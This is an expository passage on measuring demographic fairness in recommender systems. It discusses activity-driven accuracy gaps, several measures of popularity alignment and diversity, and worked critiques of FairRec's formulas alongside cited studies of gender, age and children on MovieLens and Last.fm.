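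A simulation by Yao and Huang shows why having equal numbers of women and men may not be enough to prevent unfairness. It had 300 courses and 400 students, half women and half men. In the balanced version, half of each gender enjoyed science and technology. In the unbalanced version, only a fifth of the women did, compared with four fifths of the men, and all four kinds of rating unfairness increased. A model trained on data in which most women dislike technology courses will tend to underrate those courses for the women who would enjoy them.

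Unfairness also increased when the students' real preferences stayed balanced but some groups were less likely to rate certain kinds of courses. It was worst when both problems occurred together. The experiment used matrix factorization, an older method that represents each user and item as a short list of numbers, but neural networks learn from the same kinds of incomplete records.

Activity is the second common explanation, because the model has more data to learn from when someone uses the service a lot. Analysts at Boise State University therefore wanted to remove the effect of the number of ratings from the MovieLens results before analyzing them further. *Investigating Potential Factors Associated with Gender Discrimination in Collaborative Recommender Systems* (2020) also considers how varied a user's ratings are and how far they depart from other people's ratings of the same items.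 A recommender that relies on similar users may have trouble with someone whose ratings differ from most other people's.

In the dissertation *Understanding and Mitigating Multi-Sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021), Mansoury divided men and women separately into 20 groups by each of these features. Men had longer and more varied histories on average. They also consistently received more accurate recommendations when Mansoury compared the groups, which suggests that differences in these features do not fully explain the gap in accuracy.

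Recommendation quality also depends on how popular a user's preferred items are, because a model has more examples to learn from when an item is popular. Fans of famous artists are therefore easier to serve than fans of little-known ones, and a demographic group with more mainstream tastes will tend to score higher.

Part of this advantage may come from the test itself. Ekstrand and Pera repeated their comparison with test data selected item by item instead of user by user, to cancel out the effect of popularity. Several of the smaller groups, particularly age groups, then scored substantially higher than the larger ones. A second correction for popularity left the original pattern largely unchanged. They left open which kind of test better reflects what users experience. It is therefore hard to identify the worst-served group, because the same recommender can appear to favour large groups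 in one test and small groups in another.

### Separating the causes

Age, activity and taste are connected, so comparing groups on one factor at a time can mislead. If older people use a music service less, a gap between age groups may really be a gap between light and heavy users. Neophytou and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that predicts each user's recommendation quality from several factors at once. They used an explainable boosting machine, a model that learns a separate curve for each factor and adds the results:

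predicted quality = constant + f(usage) + g(popularity of content) + h(age) + further terms

Each curve shows how quality changes with one factor while the others stay the same. The curves can have any shape, so quality might rise quickly over a user's first 50 plays and hardly at all after the first 1,000. The strongest predictors are the factors whose curves change the predictions most. Usage was the strongest, followed by the popularity of the content and then age.

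This ranking does not by itself explain the demographic gaps, because a factor can produce a gap only if it affects quality and also differs between the groups. If women and men used the service equally, for example, usage could be the best predictor of individual scores and still contribute nothing to the gap between them. Neophytou and colleagues found that both usage and the popularity of content varied significantly across demographic groups, so both are plausible contributors. Age still helped to predict quality after the model accounted for usage and popularity.

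A regression of this kind describes associations, so it can't show whether low use of a service leads to poor recommendations or the reverse. When two factors are closely related, the model may also attribute one factor's contribution to the other.

### Is a gap explained by activity still unfair?

A hypothetical service has an average recommendation quality score of 0.30 for light users and 0.50 for heavy users, regardless of gender. If 60% of the men and 30% of the women are heavy users, men average 0.42 and women 0.36. This gap of 0.06 disappears when we compare women and men who are equally active.

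One could argue that this system is fair, because it treats a woman exactly as it would treat a man with the same history, and it can't infer users' tastes from little data. On this view, the proper comparison is between equally active women and men, and only a gap that remains between them needs correcting.

The argument is weaker if a feedback loop caused the difference in activity, with many women becoming light users because the early recommendations suited men better. Comparing equally active users would then show no gap, because it would adjust for a difference that the recommender had caused. Neophytou and colleagues also hold that a gap can be unfair even when activity accounts for it.

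Even if the system did not cause the difference, its designers chose how much to rely on long histories. They could ask new users a few questions about their tastes, or use a model that works better with sparse data. Whether they should depends on what is at stake. Weaker film suggestions for occasional viewers are a minor matter, but on a job site, people who can search only now and then may most need good recommendations.

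Both figures are worth reporting. The overall gap of 0.06 describes the difference in what women and men receive. The gap among equally active users, which is zero in this example, helps locate the problem and suggests that improving recommendations for light users would do more good than a correction based on gender. To find out whether poor recommendations drive people away, an operator could follow new users from the day they join, or give a random half of them better early recommendations and see whether the difference in activity shrinks.

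## Measuring whether item popularity matches what users prefer

A tester can also compare groups by popularity alignment, which uses counts of how often people have interacted with each item. Unlike the measures of recommendation quality, it includes every recommended item, whether or not the user is known to have chosen it.

### Three meanings of popularity bias

Researchers use the term "popularity bias" for three different things, which Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, carefully separate:

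- Overall popularity is how popular the recommended items are on average, across all users.
- Concentration is how unevenly the system spreads its recommendations over the catalogue. One measure is coverage, the share of the catalogue that appears on at least one list. Another is the Gini index, which is 0 when the system recommends every item equally often and close to 1 when a few items take almost all the places.
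- Mismatch with a user's taste is the difference in popularity between the items on a user's list and the items in the same user's history.

Only the mismatch measures popularity alignment. Suppose half of a service's listeners want only hits and the other half want only obscure songs. If the system gave each half the other's lists, everyone would get the wrong music, but the other two measures, the average popularity of the recommended songs and how concentrated the recommendations are, would not change.

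Much of the earlier research on popularity bias looked at the catalogue as a whole. In the doctoral dissertation *Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, Abdollahpouri (2020) instead examined how the bias affects different people, including users with niche and mainstream tastes, and found that the standard measures often misrepresent how well a correction works for them.

A mismatch may only mean that the recommendations are not personalised enough, as *The Impact of Popularity Bias on Fairness and Calibration in Recommendation* (2019) points out. It becomes a fairness concern when it is larger for some groups than for others.

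### FairRec's popularity measure

FairRec calls its measure URP. Guo and colleagues first calculate the popularity of each item j as a percentage of the training data:

RP_j = (number of interactions with item j in the training data / size of the training data) × 100%

URP is then a difference between two averages:

URP = average RP of the recommended items − average RP of the items in the user's history

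The result is positive if the list is more popular than the history and negative if it is less popular. Guo and colleagues write that they use the absolute value and that smaller values are better, but their printed formula omits the absolute value. Without it, someone who loves blockbusters and gets only obscure films would receive a very low score, and the tester would conclude that the recommendations suit this person exceptionally well.

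The missing absolute value also allows errors to cancel out. Suppose popularity is the share of users who have watched a film. One woman's history averages 2% and another's averages 8%, and both get lists averaging 5%. The lists are three points too popular for the first woman and three points too obscure for the second. If two men both get lists that are one point too popular, the group averages are:

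| | First user | Second user | Average, as printed | Average of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +3 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Men | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the printed formula, the women's recommendations appear to match their tastes perfectly, while the men's match less well. With absolute values, the women's mismatch is three times as large as the men's. The tester has to take the absolute value for each user before averaging. FairRec also takes an absolute value when it compares two group averages, but by then the positive and negative errors within each group have cancelled out.

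The software may differ from the printed formula. To check, a tester could run rec_metrics.py, where Guo and colleagues keep the measures, on one invented user whose history averages 8% and whose list averages 5%. A result of −3 would mean the code keeps the sign, and 3 would mean it takes the absolute value.

The published gaps are also easy to misread because they look so small. On MovieLens, the largest gap between any two groups is 0.060 to 0.065, depending on the model. If the software follows the definition of RP, these figures must be percentages, because each of the 6,040 users can rate a film only once, so no film can account for more than about 0.6% of the million ratings. A gap of 0.06% is about 600 ratings per film, more than twice the average film's 258.

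The gaps barely depend on the model in two of the four data sets. Across models, the largest gap ranges from 0.0652 to 0.0656 on Amazon, even though FGCNN ranks items more accurately there than the other models, and from 0.0113 to 0.0115 on LFM360K. Much of the gap may come from users' histories and from the random candidates that Guo and colleagues use. Popular items appear in many histories, so the average item in a history is more popular than the average item in the catalogue. Suppose the average popularity of items is 8% in one group's histories and 4% in another's, and the random candidates keep it at about 2% in everyone's recommendations. The signed scores are then −6 and −2, and the gap of four points equals the difference between the histories. A test with the full catalogue would show how much of the gap the model itself creates.

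### Relative and logarithmic differences

URP treats a change from 0.1% to 1.1% the same as a change from 10% to 11%. Popularity lift instead expresses the change as a proportion of the user's starting point:

popularity lift = (average popularity of the list − average popularity of the history) / average popularity of the history

The fan of obscure films now has a lift of 1,000% and the fan of hits has a lift of 10%. This seems closer to what the two people experience. However, lift has no fixed upper limit, while it can't go below −100% because popularity can't be negative. A few users with very obscure tastes can therefore dominate a group's average.

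Kowald (2025), in *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain*, calculates one lift for a whole group from the average popularity of its users' histories and the average popularity of their recommendation lists. Errors in opposite directions can therefore cancel out in this version too.

The log popularity difference takes the logarithm of each item's popularity before averaging:

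log popularity difference = average log popularity of the list − average log popularity of the history

Doubling the popularity of every item adds 0.69 with natural logarithms, and halving it subtracts 0.69, so the scale is symmetrical. The logarithm also reduces the influence of a single huge hit. Here is how the measures describe the two women from the earlier example, if all the items in each history and list are equally popular:

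| Measure | History at 2%, list at 5% | History at 8%, list at 5% | Result for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| URP as printed | +3 points | −3 points | 0 |
| URP with absolute values | 3 points | 3 points | 3 points |
| Popularity lift, averaged over users | +150% | −37.5% | +56% |
| Popularity lift for the group | | | 0 |
| Log popularity difference | +0.92 | −0.47 | +0.22 |

The same recommendations can look perfectly matched to users' preferences, badly matched or much too popular, depending on the formula. Testers who report popularity alignment should therefore state the formula and the order in which they averaged the results.

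### Comparing the whole spread of popularity

Averages can also hide a mismatch for a single user. Suppose half the films in someone's history have a popularity of 1% and the other half 9%, and the system recommends five films that each have a popularity of 5%. URP and popularity lift are both zero, yet the list contains neither the obscure films nor the hits this person likes. To detect this, a measure has to compare the whole distribution of popularity in the history with that in the list.

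User popularity deviation, which Abdollahpouri uses in the dissertation, sorts items into three bins of low, medium and high popularity. It then calculates how far apart the shares in the history, P, and the shares in the list, Q, are, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ P log2(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log2(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The sum runs over the three bins. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the history and the list have no bin in common. But the formula ignores the order of the bins. If a user's history contains only items of low popularity, a list of medium-popularity items and a list of high-popularity items both score 1. Differences within a bin don't count, so the result depends on where the tester puts the boundaries.

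Schirmer and colleagues avoid fixed bins with a method they call popularity quantile calibration. It works as follows:

1. Choose several levels τ, such as 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%.
2. For each level, find the popularity value that this share of the recommended items does not exceed.
3. Calculate τ̂, the share of items in the user's history that do not exceed the same value.
4. Compare τ̂ with τ. If the history and the list have the same distribution, the two are equal at every level.

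Plotting τ̂ against τ gives the popularity calibration curve. A recommender that perfectly matches users' popularity preferences produces a diagonal line. The curve lies above the diagonal if the recommendations are too popular and below it if they are too obscure. If it starts above the diagonal and ends below it, the recommendations cover too narrow a range of popularity.

The popularity calibration error, or PCE, summarises the curve in one number, where m is the number of levels:

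PCE = (1/m) Σ (τ − τ̂)²

For the person who likes both obscure films and hits, every recommended film has a popularity of 5%, and half of the films in their history are less popular than that. τ̂ is therefore 50% at all five levels. The squared differences are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01, 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.09, so PCE reflects the mismatch, while URP and popularity lift do not.

PCE is less suitable for very short lists. If a recommender drew five items at random from a large pool with the same mix of popularity as the user's history, its PCE would still average 0.04 with the five levels used here, because five items can't represent the mix accurately. With 100 items and 100 levels, the average would be about 0.002. Schirmer and colleagues use the top 100 recommendations, while Guo and colleagues test lists of five. Averaging over more users doesn't remove this effect, but the effect should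 largely cancel out when a tester compares groups with equally long lists.

The calibration curves use eleven evenly spaced levels from 0 to 100%. With these levels, the printed PCE formula can't give more than 0.35, but the published average on one data set is 0.418. This could happen if, for example, the software adds up the squared differences instead of averaging them. Comparing the published values with each other is therefore safer than interpreting any of them alone.

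### Five requirements for a measure

Schirmer and colleagues propose five requirements, which they call desiderata:

- Ordinality: the measure shows whether the list is too popular or too obscure.
- Cardinality: the measure responds to small differences in popularity.
- Dispersion: the measure detects when the list covers a narrower or wider range of popularity than the history.
- Scale-invariance: the measure does not depend on the number of users, items or interactions, so a tester can compare results across data sets or over time.
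- Robustness to outliers: adding or removing one extremely popular item does not change the result much.

They judge the measures as follows:

| Measure | Ordinality | Cardinality | Dispersion | Scale-invariance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity lift | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Log popularity difference | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| User popularity deviation | no | no | no | yes | yes |
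| PCE | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Calibration curve | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Schirmer and colleagues seem too harsh when they argue that the log popularity difference depends on data set size because interaction counts grow over time. If every count doubles, the average logarithm rises by 0.69 for both the list and the history, so the difference between them stays the same. The measure would change only if some items' counts grew faster than others', which would also change popularity lift.

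They did not assess URP. Judged by their requirements, the printed version shows direction and small differences but ignores dispersion and is sensitive to outliers. Dividing by the size of the training data removes the effect of having more interactions, but an item's share also tends to shrink as the catalogue grows. This makes it hard to compare URP between a shop with 3,000 products and a music service with 140,000 tracks. Taking the absolute value would stop positive and negative differences from cancelling out, but it would also remove the direction.

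PCE also doesn't show the direction of an error, which Schirmer and colleagues accept deliberately so that errors in opposite directions can't cancel out. The calibration curve keeps the direction, but two users' curves can still cancel out when a tester averages them. For a fairness test, it makes sense to report both PCE and the curve for each group.

### Women and men in music recommendation

Lesota, Melchiorre and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems*, compared 4,415 women and 15,557 men on Last.fm. The women had listened to an average of 101 different tracks and the men to 153. For each person, the researchers generated a list of recommendations as long as the listening history. They then calculated how much the median popularity of the tracks, measured by total plays, changed from the history to the recommendations.

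The study tested five personalised algorithms. ItemKNN and SLIM recommend tracks similar to those a person has played. ALS and BPR are forms of matrix factorization. VAE, a variational autoencoder, is the only neural network. The table shows the median result for each group, calculated from the published differences. KL divergence compares how a person's listening history and recommendation list are distributed across ten levels of popularity, and is 0 if the distributions are the same.

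| Algorithm | Change in popularity, women | Change in popularity, men | KL divergence, women | KL divergence, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ItemKNN | +10% | +3% | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| SLIM | +87% | +104% | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| BPR | +4% | −6% | 1.68 | 1.09 |
| ALS | +344% | +310% | 4.84 | 4.25 |
| VAE | +793% | +716% | 5.46 | 4.66 |

Lesota and colleagues concluded that four of the five algorithms, all except SLIM, exposed women to more popularity bias than men. The algorithm mattered far more than gender. For example, ItemKNN typically matched the popularity of a woman's listening history much more closely than VAE matched that of a man's.

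The results for BPR depend on the definition of bias. Measured by the median popularity of the tracks, women's lists were slightly more popular than their histories and men's were slightly more obscure, with the women's change closer to zero. When Lesota and colleagues used the mean instead, BPR's lists were more obscure than the histories for both groups, by 44% for women and 50% for men, so women's lists were again closer to their histories. However, the KL divergence was higher for women with all five algorithms, including SLIM.

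The length of the lists may explain part of the difference. Lesota and colleagues also tested a baseline that recommends the most popular tracks to everyone. It raised the median popularity by 1,257% for women and 859% for men. A second baseline recommends random tracks, which were 91% less popular than women's histories and 86% less popular than men's. This suggests that women listened to more popular music, so the larger rise for women is more likely to come from their shorter histories than from more obscure tastes. Women with shorter histories got shorter lists, which included only the very biggest hits. The personalised algorithms could produce a similar effect if they tend to put popular tracks near the top. Short lists also make the KL divergence less stable. Repeating the test with equally long lists for everyone would help to separate the effect of gender from that of list length.

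The researchers don't report significance tests for the differences between women and men, and even statistically significant differences might be too small for listeners to notice. In *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Kowald (2024) also concludes that algorithms can amplify popularity bias more for women. But Kowald also worked on the Last.fm study, so this is not independent evidence.

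### People with little interest in popular items

Other studies group people by taste rather than demographics. Kowald's 2025 summary covers films, music and anime, with 3,000 users for each, and divides each set of users into three groups of 1,000 by their interest in popular items. The results are still relevant to demographic fairness if, for example, older people are more likely to have niche tastes.

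Kowald tested two older algorithms: UserKNN, which looks for users with similar tastes, and NMF, a form of matrix factorization. The table shows the popularity lift for each group:

| Data and algorithm | Low interest in popular items | Medium interest | High interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, UserKNN | 64% | 37% | 20% |
| MovieLens, NMF | 57% | 37% | 22% |
| MyAnimeList, UserKNN | 74% | 22% | 8% |
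| MyAnimeList, NMF | 87% | 35% | 13% |
| Last.fm, UserKNN | 52% | 82% | 80% |
| Last.fm, NMF | 10% | 17% | 33% |

For films and anime, people with little interest in popular items had by far the highest lift. In all six tests, they also had the largest errors in predicted ratings, and the mix of genres in their recommendations differed most from the mix in their histories. With UserKNN on MovieLens, for example, where ratings run from 1 to 5, the average prediction error was 0.80 for this group and 0.72 for people with a strong interest in popular films.

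The way Kowald formed the groups partly explains the pattern in the lift. People are in the low-interest group because the items in their history are unpopular, and lift divides by the popularity of that history. Even if a system gave everyone the same list, the low-interest group would have the highest lift. The mismatch is still real, but the ranking of the groups is weak evidence that an algorithm treats them differently. The errors in predicted ratings are stronger evidence because they aren't calculated from the popularity of the history.

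On Last.fm, the low-interest group had the lowest lift. Kowald attributes this to people replaying the same music, while popularity lift counts each item only once. Suppose a listener plays one hit with a popularity of 10% a hundred times and nine obscure songs with a popularity of 1% once each. If each song counts once, the listener's history averages 1.9%, and a recommendation list averaging 5% looks much too popular, with a lift of 163%. If songs are weighted by plays, the history averages 9.3%, and the same list looks too obscure, with a lift of −46%. Kowald proposes a weighted version for music, which would also suit other services where people choose the same items repeatedly, such as a grocery shop.

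### Children and other age groups

Children make up a small share of most data sets, so recommenders might serve them badly. In *The Impact of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children*, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025) tested this on the listening records of 18,065 Last.fm users, 1,215 of whom were aged 16 or younger. They compared these children with people aged 17 to 29, who supply most of the data, and people aged 30 to 65.

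The children often got better recommendations. With iALS, a matrix factorization method, NDCG was 0.0269 for children, 0.0185 for the middle group and 0.0174 for the oldest. The mix of genres in the children's lists also matched their listening histories more closely than in the other groups. The researchers suggest that this is because children like music that is popular with everyone. The test data support this explanation, particularly for 12- and 13-year-olds, whose songs held back for testing tended to be more popular. The study did not directly compare the popularity of the songs in each person's list and history, so it doesn't establish that children had better popularity alignment.

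Measuring popularity also requires choosing whose behavior to count. Ungruh and colleagues compared the 50 most popular songs overall with the 50 most popular among children, and only 46% of the songs were on both lists. Recommending the children's favorites to children, instead of the overall favorites, raised NDCG from 0.0061 to 0.0112.

URP and the other measures usually count interactions over all users, so the majority largely determines which items are popular. If half of the 1,215 children and nobody else played a song, its popularity over all 18,065 users would be only 3.4%. A child who likes such songs would appear to have niche tastes, although half of the children share them. A tester could also calculate popularity within each group to check whether the system treats a minority's favourites as obscure items.

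A follow-up study by Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues (2025), *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains*, measures how popular users' chosen items are, both overall and among users of the same age. It also compares the popularity of recommended items with that of items in users' histories. The study covers film, music and book data sets, each with between 3.7% and 8.2% children.

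Matching recommendations to past choices may be the wrong goal for children. Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues (2026) examine whether recommendations suit children's developmental maturity in *When Preference Is Not Enough*, and argue that conventional evaluation misses this. For example, a child who has watched popular horror films could get a list of equally popular and equally unsuitable ones, which would score as perfectly aligned.

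### Recommendations can also be too obscure

Schirmer and colleagues tested SASRec on two versions of MovieLens, beer ratings from RateBeer and visits to places in Tokyo from Foursquare. The average calibration curve was close to the diagonal for Foursquare but mostly below it for the other three data sets, which means that the recommended items were less popular than those in users' histories. Many studies of popularity bias start from the opposite concern, that recommenders push people toward hits.

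The differences were modest. The median recommendation by popularity should have been more popular than 50% of the items in a user's history, but it was more popular than about 45%. The mismatch was larger among the more popular recommendations, while the least popular ones showed little mismatch or a slight one in the other direction. SASRec's lists therefore covered too narrow a range of popularity, with too few of the very popular items that people had chosen in the past.

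One possible reason is that many users had already seen the biggest hits. Users in these data sets averaged between 144 and 216 interactions, and a list of 100 films new to them would soon have to include less famous ones. People often return to the same restaurant or station, which might explain why the Foursquare recommendations matched their histories better. Schirmer and colleagues did not test this explanation.

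Kowald found positive lift for all three taste groups on MovieLens, so the direction of the mismatch can vary between studies of the same film service. The studies used different algorithms, samples of users and measures, any of which could explain the difference. The direction matters because reducing the popularity of everyone's recommendations would worsen alignment for people whose lists are already too obscure. Schirmer and colleagues observed this with two such methods. Their own steering method, SPREE, adjusts popularity up or down for each user.

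They did not compare demographic groups, but the same problem could arise between them. If a service gave older users lists that were too popular and younger users lists that were too obscure, recommending less popular items to everyone would help the older users but make the younger users' lists worse. Opposite errors can also occur within a group, so a tester should report what share of its members get lists that are too popular and what share get lists that are too obscure.

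## Measuring gaps in diversity

Diversity measures compare the items on a list with each other, so they can detect a monotonous list that scores well on both recommendation quality and popularity alignment. They don't use the held-back item, and usually don't use the user's history either, so a list of varied items can score high even if the user wants none of them.

### Scoring one list

Intra-list diversity is one minus the average similarity of all pairs of items on the list. FairRec calls its version URD and uses Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features two items share divided by the number of features that at least one of them has. For films, the features can be genres. Take a list of three:

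- Film A is an action film and a thriller.
- Film B is an action film and a comedy.
- Film C is a comedy.

A and B share one of three genres, so their similarity is 1/3. A and C share no genres, so their similarity is 0, while B and C share one of two, for a similarity of 1/2. The average similarity is 0.28, which gives a diversity of 0.72.

Guo and colleagues print a slightly different formula:

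URD = 1 − 2/(k(k − 1)) × Σ Sim(v_a, v_b), summed over every item v_a and every other item v_b

This sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. The survey *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems* (2023) also sums over both orders but divides by k(k − 1), which gives a true average. FairRec's extra factor of 2 would lower the score of the three films to 0.44, and a list of identical items would score −1 instead of 0. It would also double every gap between groups without changing their ranking.

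Judging by the published scores, the software appears to use the ordinary average. With FGCNN on MovieLens, the 10% of groups with the least varied lists score 0.765, which means an average similarity of 0.235 under the ordinary formula and 0.12 under the printed one. The average similarity between two random MovieLens films, estimated from genre frequencies, is a little under 0.2. The least varied lists should be above that level, which fits 0.235 but not 0.12. Running FairRec's diversity function on the three films would show which formula it uses.

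### How the features set the scale

The largest gap between any two groups varies enormously between data sets:

| Data set | Largest diversity gap, across the four models |
|---|---|
| BlackFriday | 0.383 to 0.457 |
| MovieLens | 0.135 to 0.179 |
| Amazon | 0.0078 to 0.0098 |
| LFM360K | 0.00045 to 0.00054 |

Diversity gaps depend partly on the features used to describe items, so a much smaller gap for music than for film does not mean that the music recommenders treat groups hundreds of times more equally. MovieLens has only 18 genres, so films often overlap, while the LFM360K items probably share features so rarely that almost every list scores close to 1. A list of five contains ten pairs, and each pair with identical features lowers the score by 0.1. The film gap of 0.18 therefore corresponds to nearly two extra identical pairs per list, and the music gap of 0.0005 to one extra pair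 in every 200 lists. If a tester replaced the music features with ten broad genres, the same lists could produce much larger gaps.

A diversity score also depends on which item features it compares. Informfully's *Diversity Metrics*, the documentation of a toolkit for news recommenders, describes separate scores for an article's category, title, sentiment and political party. Five articles about an election share a category but may cover five different parties. So a demographic group can have the most varied lists by one feature and the least varied by another.

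A catalogue may label the items one group prefers in more detail than those another group prefers. If it divides rock into twenty subgenres but files all West African music under "world", a varied list of West African songs will look uniform. Differences in measured diversity between countries would then partly reflect how the catalogue is labelled.

A gap also doesn't show how varied the lists are overall. Wide&Deep has the largest gap on MovieLens, 0.1786, and Guo and colleagues conclude that it gives users the least diverse recommendations. But a model that scores 0.95 for one group and 0.77 for another has a larger gap than one that scores 0.40 for everyone, even though it gives both groups more diverse lists.

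For Wide&Deep on MovieLens, the gap between women and men is only 0.0014, or one identical pair in about 70 lists. The gap rises to 0.0237 when the groups are also split by age, and to 0.1786 when they are split by occupation as well.

### Coverage, entropy and learned distances

Category coverage counts how many genres appear on a list. Entropy also considers how evenly the list is divided between them:

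entropy = −Σ p log2 p, where p is each genre's share of the list

*From Atom to Community* (2026) reports measures of coverage, entropy and intra-list distance side by side for a recommender built on language-model agents. All three favoured the new system over an earlier one, but they don't always agree. Here are two invented lists of ten films, each with a single genre:

| | 5 dramas, 5 comedies | 7 dramas, 1 comedy, 1 horror film, 1 western |
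|---|---|---|
| Genres covered | 2 | 4 |
| Entropy | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| Intra-list diversity | 0.56 | 0.53 |

The second list covers more genres, but its seven dramas form 21 pairs of the same genre, compared with 20 such pairs on the first list. If women received the first list and men the second, which group appeared to get more variety would depend on the measure used.

*Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems* reports the criticism that diversity scores based on distance don't reliably match what users experience. The critics proposed binomial diversity instead, which multiplies a score for covering many genres by a score for not repeating them, and accounts for the length of the list.

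Some catalogues have no usable labels. Logé (2025), in *Looking for Fairness in Recommender Systems*, proposes using the vectors that a matrix factorization model learns for its items. Items that appeal to the same people tend to have similar vectors. The normalized intra-list latent distance, or nILLD, adds up the distances between all pairs on a list and divides by the largest sum that any k items in the catalogue could reach:

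nILLD = sum of distances on the list / largest possible sum for k items

The result lies between 0 and 1. Finding the exact maximum can take a lot of computation, since the films in MovieLens alone can form about seven quadrillion different lists of five. A tester would usually have to estimate the maximum instead.

Logé hopes that normalization will make recommenders comparable, but each model measures distance with its own vectors. Using one fixed set of vectors for every model would avoid this problem. Normalization also wouldn't make FairRec's film and music gaps comparable. If a catalogue contains five items with no features in common, the maximum Jaccard distance is already 1, so dividing by it changes nothing.

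Distances between learned item vectors can also bias the test against a group. Training usually keeps the vectors of rarely rated items short, so these items may appear close together even when they have little in common. A group that prefers them could then seem to receive uniform lists. A tester with only black-box access can't see the vectors and would need labels or vectors from another source.

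### Variety across a group

All of these measures describe one list at a time. Aggregate diversity describes many lists together, for example by counting the distinct items across them. *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems* points out that neither kind of diversity implies the other.

A demographic group can have high diversity within each member's list but none across members' lists. For example, a service might show every woman the same five films from five genres, and each man five films from a single genre that suits him. Measured by genre, the women's lists have perfect intra-list diversity and the men's have none, yet the service treats all women as if they had the same taste. A tester can detect this by comparing different women's lists.

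Counting the different items recommended across a group tends to give larger groups higher counts, because they receive more lists and so have more chances to include each item. To compare groups fairly, a tester has to sample the same number of people from each.

### Women and men on Last.fm

In *Investigating gender fairness of recommendation algorithms in the music domain*, Melchiorre, Rekabsaz and colleagues (2021) measured both accuracy and variety, using the same sample of Last.fm users as Lesota and colleagues. They trained six algorithms on 60% of the users. They then gave each algorithm 80% of the tracks that a new user had played and checked how many of the remaining tracks appeared in its list of ten recommendations. They did this five times with different splits so that each user was tested once.

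The diversity score is based on the entropy of the artists on each list. Coverage is the share of all tracks that appear on at least one list in the group.

| Algorithm | NDCG, men | NDCG, women | Diversity, men | Diversity, women | Coverage, men | Coverage, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 0.378 | 0.315 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 10.0% | 4.5% |
| ItemKNN | 0.313 | 0.259 | 0.983 | 0.985 | 13.5% | 5.1% |
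| ALS | 0.251 | 0.205 | 0.979 | 0.980 | 5.2% | 2.8% |
| MultiVAE | 0.197 | 0.173 | 0.984 | 0.987 | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| BPR | 0.129 | 0.117 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 11.5% | 4.6% |
| Most popular tracks | 0.045 | 0.049 | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All five personalised algorithms ranked tracks more accurately for men than for women. The gap was largest for SLIM, the most accurate algorithm, whose NDCG was 17% lower for women. Recall of the held-back tracks was also higher for men, by 0.009 to 0.052. When the researchers repeated women's histories in the training data until both genders were equally represented, SLIM's NDCG gap shrank only from 0.063 to 0.060.

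The diversity gaps favoured women but never exceeded 0.003. Four were statistically significant, but no listener would notice a difference that small. Women could therefore receive clearly less accurate lists without the diversity scores showing a problem.

However, the score is too insensitive to rule out a larger difference in variety. Melchiorre and colleagues divide each list's entropy by the maximum for the number of artists on that list. Ten tracks by ten different artists therefore score 1, but so do ten tracks split evenly between two artists. Ten tracks by nine artists, one of them appearing twice, score slightly less, at 0.985. Dividing by the maximum for ten tracks would instead give these three lists scores of 1, 0.30 and 0.94. Even then, a list of ten different artists who all sound alike would score 1.

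Group size could explain why the coverage gaps look much larger. In each round, about 883 women received ten tracks each, so their lists could include at most 8,830 of the roughly 100,000 tracks, or 8.8%. The lists of the roughly 3,111 men could include at most 31%. Comparing the women with 883 randomly chosen men would show whether any gap remained.

### Evidence on age

*How Personal Characteristics Shape User Exploration of Diverse Movie Recommendations* (2026) offers a little evidence on age from a user study of a film recommender made up of several language-model agents. Older participants chose films from a somewhat wider range of genres, as measured by entropy, while gender had no significant effect. The age coefficient was 0.082 (standard error 0.035), only just significant at the 5% level. The study tested many other characteristics, so chance could easily have produced one such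 result. The difference may also come from what people chose rather than what the system offered them.

The same study asked participants how diverse the recommendations seemed. More extraverted people rated them as less diverse, and more conscientious people as more diverse. If such traits differ between demographic groups, equal scores may not mean the groups experience equal variety.

The evidence described here on demographic groups is thin and doesn't establish that women, older people or people from any particular country generally get less varied lists.

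### Equal diversity or matching diversity

The ideal under FairRec's diversity gap is equal average diversity across groups. The alternative is to compare each user's recommendations with that user's history, as popularity alignment does.

The case for matching starts from differences in taste, which led Yao and Huang to reject equal average predictions. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) takes the same view. People may also differ in how much variety they want. When a system adds an unfamiliar genre to the list of someone who loves only one, it has to remove something that person would probably have preferred.

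Calibration matches the mix of categories in the recommended list to the mix in the user's history. Someone whose history is 80% drama and 20% comedy would get four dramas and one comedy in a list of five. A simpler test compares the intra-list diversity of the history with that of the list. Their different lengths don't bias the comparison, because a random sample of items from the history has, on average, the same diversity as the whole history.

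The number of categories in a list can depend on the list's length. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that readers with broad interests had an average of 10.2 themes in their histories but 7.2 in their recommendations. That may be a real loss of variety, or the histories may contain more themes simply because they contain more books. Grouping readers by the variety of their histories may also partly explain the result, as with Kowald's taste groups.

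Logé rejects past behavior as the standard because of the feedback loop. If a person's feed has shown only one political perspective, their history will be narrow, and the system will treat that as a narrow interest. Matching recommendations to that history would preserve the filter bubble that the test is meant to find. On this view, the system should offer people variety even if they haven't shown an interest in it.

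The two standards can favour different systems. In this invented example, older users have less varied histories than younger users:

| | Diversity of histories | Lists from system A | Lists from system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older users | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Younger users | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

System A's lists are as varied as each group's history, but there is a diversity gap of 0.30 between the groups. System B has no gap, but its lists are more varied than older users' histories and less varied than younger users'. FairRec would report A as unfair, and a test comparing the diversity of users' lists with that of their histories would report B as a poor fit for both groups.

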